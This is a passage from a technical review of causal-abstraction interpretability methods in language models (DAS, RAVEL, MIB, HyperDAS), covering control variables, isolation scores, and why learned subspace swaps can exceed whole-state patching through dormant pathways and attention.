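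The construction of the MoNLI pairs weakens this contrast. To avoid meaningless combinations such as "car" and "tree", the experimenters chose a new second word that was more general or more specific than the base's first word, then placed the new pair in a sentence template. This seems to mean that the base and source had the same first word. Suppose the base goes from "dog" to "animal", which is an entailment, and the source goes from "dog" to "poodle", which is not. Giving the base the source's second word produces "dog" and "poodle", which removes the entailment. Giving the base the source's relation also removes it. The word-identity and relation hypotheses would therefore predict the same label on every pair of this kind, and a subspace holding only the relation could pass the test for word identity.

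The scores fit this explanation. Geiger and colleagues got 0.93 when they searched the whole state for word identity at rank 128, and 0.98 when they searched for the same number of dimensions inside the 256-dimensional relation subspace, even though the wider search could have reached the same solutions. The search that found the relation subspace had probably already found directions that switch the relation, and the word-identity labels rewarded the same switch. BERT may still store the two words separately, but the 0.98 is not strong evidence that it does.

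A source that goes from "animal" to "mammal" would separate the hypotheses. Not every animal is a mammal, so the source is not an entailment. Copying its relation should therefore remove the entailment from the base, but copying only the word "mammal" leaves the base with "dog" and "mammal", which is still an entailment.

It helps to count how often two causal models disagree before running a search. If they give the same counterfactual label on 90% of pairs, a perfect representation of one variable will score 0.90 for the other. Reporting IIA separately on the remaining 10% would show which hypothesis the network follows. Splitting a subspace that behaves like one variable is most useful after this check, because it can then show whether the subspace really represents two other variables.

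### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

Wu and colleagues also compared four causal models of the task in which Alpaca judges whether a price lies between two bounds. All four always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The first model checks only the lower bound before the final step, and the second checks both bounds. The third computes the midpoint of the interval and then the price's distance from it. The fourth passes the interval to the final step.

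| Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both bound checks | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Midpoint of the interval | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The interval itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.12 |

The random-rotation baseline is needed because the causal models produce different mixtures of labels. Swapping the midpoint or the interval changes the answer less often than swapping a bound check does, so an ineffective intervention scores higher for those two models. The two bound-check models exceed their random-rotation scores by about three to four times the margin of the other two, so 0.72 is weaker support for the interval hypothesis than it might seem without the baseline. The bound-check models also score highly at a few sites in a regular pattern, whereas the other two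 have moderate scores almost everywhere.

The comparison puts the interval hypothesis at a disadvantage in two ways. First, a bound check has two values, but a midpoint can be any amount of money within a range, so a subspace has more information to transfer. Second, the bounds come before the price in the prompt, and apart from one control token, Wu and colleagues intervened only from the price onwards. Alpaca could store the interval at the earlier tokens and retrieve it from there when needed, in which case swapping a later state would not replace it. The low score shows that the later tokens do not carry the interval in an easily swapped form. Intervening on the tokens that contain the bounds would test the hypothesis more directly.

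### When several algorithms fit one network

Even a fair comparison of causal models may not identify a single best one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways. For example, one algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that only the first is true. Another computes "a without b" and "b without a", then checks whether either is true.

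Méloux and colleagues chose two algorithms for XOR, tried every way of assigning groups of neurons to the algorithms' variables, and kept the assignments with an IIA of exactly 1.00. After removing any that a larger assignment already covered, they had 159, with at least one for each algorithm. They then trained many networks with two to five units per hidden layer. The median number of perfect assignments grew from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

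These counts include some harmless cases. If a network has two copies of the same variable, each copy counts as a separate explanation, though both support the same algorithm. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms can both score 1.00. The network may compute the variables of both, or the interventions may be too few to distinguish them. Two binary inputs give only 16 base-source pairs, and adding noise to the inputs creates no new logical cases.

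The study used groups of whole neurons, not learned rotations. Any group of neurons in a layer is also a subspace, so DAS has more candidates to choose from. But richer tasks give an algorithm more ways to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of perfect assignments fell as the number of operations rose to four, then stopped changing significantly. Nobody knows whether large language models have the same problem, because nobody can list all their candidate explanations.

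Méloux and colleagues suggest that non-uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control what a network does. It matters a great deal for a claim that the network runs one particular algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation did not settle the choice in their experiments. They suggest checking each explanation in several ways and using stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Wu and colleagues also say that a causal model with perfect IIA may not be the only correct one. An experimenter who tests four algorithms can reject those that fail a fair test, but can conclude only that the winner is the best of those four.

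### Choosing a control variable

CausalGym's control pairs a real variable with irrelevant answers. The opposite control keeps the real answers but pairs them with a variable that the network is not expected to use. In "The author near the senators", that variable could be the preposition, with a control causal model that outputs "is" after "near" and "are" after "behind", regardless of the subject. If DAS can make the verb depend on the preposition nearly as well as on the subject's number, the score for number is weak evidence of how the network chooses verbs.

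For the comparison to be fair, the control variable should resemble the real one in everything except its role in the network:

- It should have the same number of values. A two-valued preposition is a fair match for grammatical number, but the identity of the noun is not.
- Its labels should have the same balance, and the swap should change the correct answer equally often.
- The search should have the same number of training pairs. Geiger and colleagues used 24,000 for the two-variable MoNLI model and 10,000 for its rivals, which made the rivals' pairs easier to memorise.
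- Its value should be computable from the input by a rule that also covers new inputs. Shuffled labels fail this condition, so they cannot test generalisation.
- It should be irrelevant to the output. The number of "senators" would be a poor choice, because a network may sometimes let the nearest noun influence the verb. The experimenter can check this by changing the control variable in ordinary inputs and measuring whether the answer moves.

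The hidden state at the site must also contain the control variable. If a probe cannot decode the preposition there, a low control score shows only that there was nothing to swap. Both searches should use the same rank, choice of sites and number of seeds, and the paper should report both scores as well as their difference. A selectivity of 0.30 could come from scores of 0.95 and 0.65, where the control search does fairly well on an irrelevant variable, or from 0.80 and 0.50, where it finds nothing.

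A single control variable may be unusually easy or hard to steer, as the verb "give" was on two CausalGym tasks, so testing several controls provides a range for comparison. If the real variable were no easier to steer than 19 similar controls, it would have a one in twenty chance of scoring highest.

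## Testing that other attributes stay unchanged

Even a subspace that scores far above every control variable may carry more than the hypothesized variable. Suppose an experimenter is looking for the subspace that encodes a city's country in a language model. The base input is "Paris is in the country of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". When the experimenter replaces the subspace's value in the base run with its value from the source run, the model answers "Japan". If every test pair asks about countries, copying the entire hidden state for "Tokyo", or just a subspace that holds the city's name, may work just as well.

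Repeating the swap on prompts about other attributes can show whether those attributes also changed. If only the country has changed, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" and "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If it produces "Japanese" or "Asia", either the subspace carried more than the country or the model infers those answers from the country.

### RAVEL's three scores

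The RAVEL benchmark of Huang and colleagues measures both requirements. Let $A(e)$ be the value of attribute A for the entity e in the base input, let e′ be the entity in the source input s, and let $b_A$ be a base input that asks for A. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer after a swap of the subspace for A, then

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\left[\hat{y}(b_A, s) = A(e')\right],$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr\left[\hat{y}(b_B, s) = B(e)\right],$$

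$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right),$$

where n is the number of attributes. For Paris and Tokyo, the ideal swap and two trivial ones give these results.

| What the swap copies | Country | Language | Continent | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | France | French | Europe | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The country only | Japan | French | Europe | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
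| Everything | Japan | Japanese | Asia | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A Disentangle score is therefore unimpressive until it clearly exceeds 0.50.

Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama 2 7B with 23 attributes of five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They intervened at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other four kinds. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five kinds.

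| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the full hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned selection of neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

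A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The SAE in this experiment had 16,384 features, and a classifier picked out those related to each attribute. The SAE's score is about what changing nothing would give, since Llama 2 7B nearly always answers the filtered questions correctly. For example, for a city's language, the SAE had an Iso of 91.8% but a Cause of only 5.0%. Some of its errors may come from its imperfect reconstruction of the hidden state, a problem that a rotation does not have.

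Copying the full state did worse than changing nothing. A Disentangle score below 50% means that the share of other answers the swap made wrong was larger than the share of intended answers it changed. This is possible because an answer can become wrong without becoming the source's answer. Many names take several tokens, so replacing the state at the last one may leave the model with a mixture of two names.

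### Training for isolation

Standard DAS trains only for Cause, so nothing discourages it from copying other attributes. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds a penalty for each unintended change:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(B).$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. The first uses the source entity's value of A as the label, and the second uses the base entity's value of B. The effect on cities outside the training set was large.

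| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Swapping the standard DAS subspace for country changed the country answer as intended 83.8% of the time (Cause), but left the other answers intact only 30.1% of the time (Iso), so the subspace probably held something closer to the city's identity. The penalty for changing other attributes raised average Iso by 38 points and lowered Cause by 16.

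Isolation can weaken a swap, as a simplified case shows. Suppose later layers read the country along one direction of the hidden state and the language along another, with an angle θ between them. A swap that leaves the language reading unchanged must move the state at right angles to the language direction, so at most a fraction sin θ of that movement reaches the country reading. At 90° the swap can keep its full strength, at 30° it can keep half, and at 0° it can't change one attribute without the other. Rank also matters, as Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally had higher Cause and lower Iso scores.

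For verbs, the penalty almost stopped the swap from working. With standard DAS, swapping the subspace for past tense produced the source verb's past tense 92.0% of the time, but left only 11.9% of the other answers intact. With multi-task DAS, those figures were 1.2% and 88.4%. As with cities in early layers, layer 7 may represent only which verb the text contains, and then no subspace there would hold the past tense alone. Averaged over all verb attributes, the Disentangle scores were similar, at 51.8% for DAS and 49.5% for multi-task DAS, so readers can't distinguish these nearly opposite failures unless a paper reports Cause and Iso separately.

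Training for isolation also makes a high Iso score less surprising, because the search selected the subspace partly for that score. A stricter test would leave one attribute out of the penalty and check whether it still stays unchanged. The strictness of the test also depends on which attributes are protected. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses the same kind of loss to find a city's language in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, with continent and time zone as the protected attributes. Country would be a stricter choice, because it is much harder to separate from language.

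Even with high scores on both measures, the search could still be using a dormant pathway that happens to affect only one kind of answer, or the subspace may hold only part of the variable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAVEL to compare SAEs and points out that changing a few features can redirect the output even when many more represent the concept. Two of its other tests therefore set features to zero and check how far this removes the concept. An experimenter could similarly erase a DAS subspace and test whether a probe can still decode the variable from what remains.

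### When the network ties two attributes together

A low Iso score may accurately describe the network. When an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, RAVEL's ideal outcome is that the network still places Paris in Europe and still gives its language as French. But if the network infers the language from the country, changing the country should also change the language, and even a perfect subspace for country would get a low Iso score. The benchmark treats the attributes as separate variables, a hypothesis that may be false of the network.

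Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives, so the difficulty is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method's search. But all five methods swapped linear subspaces or sets of neurons at the same token, so the attributes could still be separable elsewhere or with a non-linear map.

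The format of the answers can also link two attributes. Most time zones in the data have names that begin with a continent, such as "Asia/Shanghai". When Huang and colleagues swapped the subspace that standard DAS found for continent, the time zone changed 62% of the time. Much of this may be due to the shared first word. An average over all the other attributes would hide such a case, so a table with one score for each pair of attributes is more useful.

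Comparing layers can help distinguish a poor search from attributes that are truly entangled in the network. With multi-task DAS, Iso for a city's country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the entanglement at the earlier layer did not persist throughout the network. If adding a penalty for side effects improves Iso without lowering Cause, the original search was inadequate. If Iso improves only as Cause collapses, as happened for the past tense, the network may not represent the attribute separately at that site.

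### Counterfactual pairs in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, extends this kind of test beyond facts about entities. Its causal-variable track covers multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions (ARC), two-digit addition, indirect object identification and the country, continent and language attributes from RAVEL. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, though each task uses only some of them.

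For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. One base input is a question about the colour of salmon meat, with the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink). MIB uses three kinds of source input to separate the position from the label. The last two columns assume an intervention just before the output, where copying everything always gives the source's answer.

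| Change in the source input | Source's answer | Swap the position | Swap the label | Copy nothing | Copy everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C | D | C |
| The labels become E, Z, F and L | L | D | L | D | L |
| Both changes | F | C | F | D | F |

In a test for the position, only the third kind rules out both trivial strategies. Copying everything succeeds with the first kind, and copying nothing succeeds with the second. In a test for the label, copying everything always succeeds, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a subspace isolates the label.

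The results for Llama 3.1 8B show the same contrast. Each cell gives the average IIA over layers in percent, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, colour questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position, ARC (Easy) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
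| Carried one, addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is consistently the best method. It has the best average over layers in every row here, but on addition in Gemma its best layer reached only 35%, against 43% for selected neurons. In GPT-2 small, indirect object identification is scored by squared error. DAS separated the position of the repeated name from the name itself better than swapping whole attention heads did, with errors of 2.20 and 2.08 compared with 2.45 and 2.82.

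In the RAVEL part of MIB, half of the base inputs are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. Copying the full vector therefore tends to fail on the second half, as Tanyel and Ayvaz also note, and copying nothing fails on the first half. Either should score about 50%. The scores can be higher when the two cities share a value, because even a swap with no effect then gets credit. This probably explains much of the full vector's 62% for continent, since two cities are often on the same continent. DAS scores 83%, which is 33 points above 50% but only 21 above the full vector.

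The addition task shows how badly chosen pairs can make a variable seem present when it is not. The ones digits produce a carried one in 17 + 75 = 92 but not in 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carried one from the first sum also gives 82, so an intervention that copied the entire answer from the second sum would pass the test. On pairs like this, DAS seemed to find the carried one in Llama's middle layers. Mueller and colleagues suspect that it had instead found the answer's tens digit, which always changed with the carried one in these pairs. On randomly chosen sums, where the two vary independently, the alignment failed completely.

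### More powerful searches

Only one team entered the causal-variable track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition based on MIB. It submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated features through a small neural network and a tanh function during training, and the other uses only the tanh. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the simpler version reached 89% for continent, 79% for country and 79% for language at the best layer of Llama 3.1. These scores are 6 to 15 points higher than those of DAS, but the simpler version did not improve on DAS for the carried one.

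Arad and colleagues warn that expressive maps can find variables that the model lacks, and they call for more controls. Testing isolation offers limited protection against this, since a flexible enough map could also learn to preserve the other answers. However, they say the extra neural network is used only during training. If the map is still a rotation at test time, the gain may come from a better search. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, because Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best baseline settings.

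*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the search much more freedom by training a second neural network to select which tokens to pair and to construct a subspace of rank 128. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's hidden states on both inputs. The results on RAVEL with Llama 3 8B, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Cities: Cause | Cities: Iso | Disentangle, all entity types |
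|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one network for all entity types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all entity types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

Sun and colleagues warn that such a network may add information to the model instead of only locating it. They found one clear shortcut, which arises when the task is to swap a city's latitude but the base input is about its country. The second network can detect the mismatch and make no intervention, so Iso is perfect even if the latitude subspace also contains the country. To prevent this, they hid the mention of the attribute and every later token from the network, so that it could not detect which attribute the base input was about.

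HyperDAS can also score well without matching tokens one to one, because it can blend the states of several tokens during training. Three versions with very different blends all reached a Disentangle score of about 94% on occupations, but two of them failed when the test required each source token to match a single base token. One had spread a single source token over most of the base text, and the other had mixed all the hidden states together. The final method penalises the first pattern during training and enforces one-to-one matches at test time.

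The symmetric version requires HyperDAS to treat the base and source inputs alike when it selects tokens. This is reasonable because the place where a model stores a variable shouldn't depend on which input the experimenter calls the source. Without this requirement, HyperDAS usually read a city's attribute from the last token of the name in the source but wrote it to the second-to-last token in the base. The symmetric version did slightly better on cities and physical objects but much worse on verbs, which removed most of HyperDAS's average advantage over multi-task DAS.

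These restrictions also do not address the fact that HyperDAS can construct a new subspace for each pair after reading both inputs, while DAS must use one subspace for every pair. HyperDAS's subspaces for the same attribute resemble each other, but even small adjustments could carry information from the second network. A direct test would fix one subspace and one rule for choosing tokens for each attribute, then measure Cause and Iso again on new entities. If the scores stayed high, that would mean the second network had mainly helped to find the subspace, whereas a sharp drop would mean the original scores had depended partly on its adjustments for each pair.

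## Comparing the learned subspace with swapping the whole state

Whole-state patching, which copies the entire hidden state at a site from the source run, gives a direct reference for a DAS effect at that site. It needs no training, so it can transfer only what the source run computed there. A learned subspace often moves the output further than the whole state does, even though it is only part of that state. On the CausalGym benchmark of Arora and colleagues, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching.

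In a November 2026 paper, Tanyel and Ayvaz call the difference between the two effects the "excess" and ask whether it comes from the network or from the objective used to train the subspace.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let δ again be the difference between the source and base states, and g the gradient of the log odds of the source's answer. For small differences, copying the whole state changes the log odds by g·δ. If the columns of P span the learned subspace, this effect splits into two terms:

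$$g\cdot\delta = g\cdot PP^{\top}\delta + g\cdot(\delta - PP^{\top}\delta).$$

The first term is the effect of the learned subspace, and the second is the effect of the rest of the state. They always add up to the effect of the whole state, so the subspace can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest would push the output back towards the base's answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a state of two numbers. The inputs change only the first number, so δ is (1, 0). The table shows the results for two gradients.

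| Gradient g | What the swap copies | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Best single direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (1, 1) | Everything else | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Best single direction | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | Everything else | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

As in a random network, the best direction lies halfway between δ and g. When the gradient is (1, 1), swapping along this direction changes the second number by 0.354, although the inputs never change that number. Copying the rest of the state would undo this change. The "push back" therefore only removes what the swap introduced, and no mechanism in the network opposes the variable.

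The direction that best matches the variable in this example is the first axis, along which the inputs differ. Swapping along it has an effect of 1, so the direction with the higher score is less faithful. With the gradient (0, 1), the output does not depend on the variable at this site, but swapping along a single direction can still have an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest form of the dormant pathway described by Makelov and colleagues.

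### The largest possible excess

With many pairs, the possible effects depend on an average of the gradients and state differences:

$$M = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[g\delta^{\top} + \delta g^{\top}\right].$$

To first order, swapping along one direction $a$ has a mean effect of $a^{\top}Ma$, which lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$. Swapping a subspace of rank $k$ has a mean effect of $\mathrm{tr}(P^{\top}MP)$, which lies between the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the $k$ largest. Swapping the whole state has a mean effect equal to the sum of all the eigenvalues. An experimenter can compute these limits before any training.

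The calculation becomes simpler when every pair contrasts the same two answers and the site is the last state before the output. The gradients of all pairs then point in almost the same direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the average change of the state, the best single direction exceeds the whole state by a factor of

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The factor is 1 when the two directions coincide, 1.21 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. In the language models that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of 3.3. Most of the change in the state does not directly affect the choice between the two answers, so swapping along the best direction can have a much larger effect than swapping the whole state.

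In this situation, a higher rank does not raise the maximum until the subspace is the whole state. That explains why the rank curves on two-answer tasks were flat. With more answers, one direction may not work for every pair, which is why DAS needed a higher rank to outperform swapping the whole state on IOI with twenty names.

This analysis ignores terms of second and higher order in δ. The approximation is good at the last state, where the sum of the eigenvalues was typically within 4% of the measured effect of swapping the whole state, and θ predicted the largest effect to within about 2% to 6%, depending on the model. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final logits (the scores from which a model computes its output probabilities).

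### Changing only the training objective

The eigenvalues show what a subspace could do, but the training objective determines which subspace DAS finds. To isolate the effect of the objective, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained rank-1 DAS with several objectives, starting each from the same three random directions. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks from six published sources. They dropped combinations of model and task that had too few test pairs or no clear effect of the input, which left 1,168.

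They first intervened on the last state before the output. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow it, so copying this state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. It is natural to measure the results relative to this total effect.

| Training objective | Typical effect, as a multiple of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, as in standard DAS | 1.64 to 3.00, depending on the model |
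| Matching the source run's next-token distribution | 0.91 to 1.06, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at the total effect | Within 3% of 1.00 |

Cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could do so. The models, data and starting directions were the same in every row, so the objective must account for the difference. Of the three objectives, only cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect after the swap has matched the source run.

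Of the 28 exceptions, 27 have the same cause. The base answer was "ever", to which the models gave a typical probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering that probability further would greatly raise the log odds but barely change the cross-entropy, so DAS left much of the possible effect unused.

Another possible explanation is that the base and source differ in a second feature that weakens the effect of swapping the whole state. For example, CausalGym's number-agreement pairs can change the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt six of these tasks so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

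The excess also persists on held-out pairs. With new IOI templates and two names, DAS exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases. The result was different after a larger shift in the text, where a sentiment direction trained on one film-review template typically had only 0.83 times the total effect on other templates. But in about half of those cases no direction could clearly exceed the total effect, so the new text had mostly removed the chance of an excess.

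The effect of DAS relative to the total effect grew with model size, by a median of 16% to 29% per task from the smallest to the largest of three models in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

### Sites that the network hardly uses

At earlier layers, a single token position usually carries only part of the input's effect, so the experimenter has to measure the reference separately at each site. Across 78 tasks in the six smallest models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of sentence region and layer.

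A cell might matter only in combination with another part of the sentence, so they also measured how much each cell added when copied together with one other region of the same layer, and kept the larger of the two effects. Whole-state patching still had no significant positive effect at 4,630 cells, but DAS had one at 4,300 of them. The DAS effects there were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43. An experimenter who saw an effect that large could easily conclude that the network stores the variable at that site.

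Much of the excess comes from attention, through which the state at one token position draws on the states at others. If the attention weight from the last word to a site is very small, replacing the state there has little effect on the output. Swapping along a learned direction can raise that weight even when the difference between base and source does not affect it. The geometry is the same as before, with the gradient of the attention score in place of the gradient of the log odds.

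In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Copying in the whole layer-10 state at "cherished" from a negative review produces 0.09 of the total effect, while swapping along the DAS direction produces 0.86. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect also fell to 0.09. Over all cells, holding these weights fixed removed 58% of the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect, but only 10% of the whole-state effect itself.

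Training DAS with a squared error whose target is the total effect still produces excess effects inside the network, because most sites there should contribute less than the total. With this loss, DAS produced effects at 4,354 of the 4,630 cells where whole-state patching showed none. When the target was instead each cell's own whole-state effect, DAS came close to matching it. This is useful evidence about where the excess comes from, but DAS matches partly because the loss trains it to, and the match does not show that the new direction represents the variable.

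A direction can exceed the whole-state effect without being trained. The average difference between the two classes of states and the average gradient each gave slightly less than the whole-state effect when summed over cells, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times the whole-state effect.

### Re-reading two published results

In CausalGym, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. The benchmark takes each method's best region in each layer, so the two methods can be scored at different regions. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps of scores in six models and found that DAS did not gain its lead by finding better regions. When they compared both methods at the regions where DAS did best, DAS led by as much as it did when each method was scored at its own best regions.

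They also found an error in the released code, which passes the base and source token positions to the intervention in the wrong order. The error has no effect on ten of the 29 tasks, where the two positions are the same. On the other 19, correcting the order raised the scores of linear probes and differences between class averages to nearly the level of whole-state patching. DAS still scored higher than every other method on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran. The published table therefore probably understates the simpler methods' scores, but the error does not explain DAS's lead.

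The other result is the score of 109.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported for their sentiment direction. Their code patches this direction at every token position of a layer. Patching the whole state at all those positions is equivalent to replacing the input, so it would score exactly 100%. In the re-run of seven models, the uncertainty band included 100% for six and lay below it for one. The least clear case was the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which scored 198.8%. Its band included 100% only because of a small-sample correction that Tanyel and Ayvaz chose after seeing some of the results.

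This example also fits the theory less well than the others. The code trains the direction only at the adjective and then patches it at every position, so the objective did not directly reward a large effect at the site that produced the published score.

### Why accuracy can hide the excess

IIA measures whether the intended answer comes out ahead, not by how much, so if whole-state patching already gets every pair right, DAS cannot score higher. Both methods had perfect IIA in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the total effect at the last state.

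Where whole-state patching still fails on some pairs, the excess effect of DAS can raise accuracy. Cross-entropy DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases. Its typical accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching and 0.86 to 0.94 for squared-error DAS. Whole-state patching at this site reproduces the network's own accuracy on the source inputs, so cross-entropy DAS was often raising accuracy above the network's own. A benchmark based on accuracy would rank cross-entropy above the squared error, even though the squared error matches the network's own effect more closely.

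### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state, alone and together with one other region of the layer. Choose between the two on training pairs, then report the effect on test pairs with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose.
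3. If the whole-state effect is not significantly above zero, do not treat a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. A report for the word "cherished" at layer 10 would look like this, with effects given as multiples of the total effect.

| DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
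| 0.86 | 0.102 (0.093 to 0.110) | 8.5 (7.8 to 9.3) | 0.09 |

The comparison shows that the network passes only about a tenth of the effect through the verb's state at this layer, and that the learned direction gets most of the remainder by changing attention. From the DAS score alone, the state would seem to carry most of the sentiment. For the adjective "sweet" at layer 8, by contrast, DAS has an effect of 0.53 and swapping the whole state has an effect of 0.54, so there is no sign of an excess in the DAS effect.

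The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. It works for directions found by any method.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already disagreed over what such effects mean. Makelov and colleagues described them as an interpretability illusion. They distinguish two directions in such a pathway, a "disconnected" one that later layers ignore and a "dormant" one that could affect the output but barely varies between ordinary inputs.

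Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Swapping the third unit gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units gives the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An experimenter who saw only the output could not tell which swap used the network's normal pathway.

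Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The two prompts in each pair differed only in which name they introduced first. The order of the names was again the hypothesised variable, so swapping it should make the network choose the wrong name.

They trained one direction in the residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds its output, and another in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, both at the last token in layer 8. In the table, a drop of 100% means that the network scores the right and wrong names equally on average, and a larger drop means that it scores the wrong name higher.

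| What the patch copies | Drop in the preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning they don't affect the output. Removing the disconnected part of the DAS direction reduced its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This suggests that the direction relied on differences between inputs that the network normally discards. Copying the whole MLP activation had a slightly negative effect.

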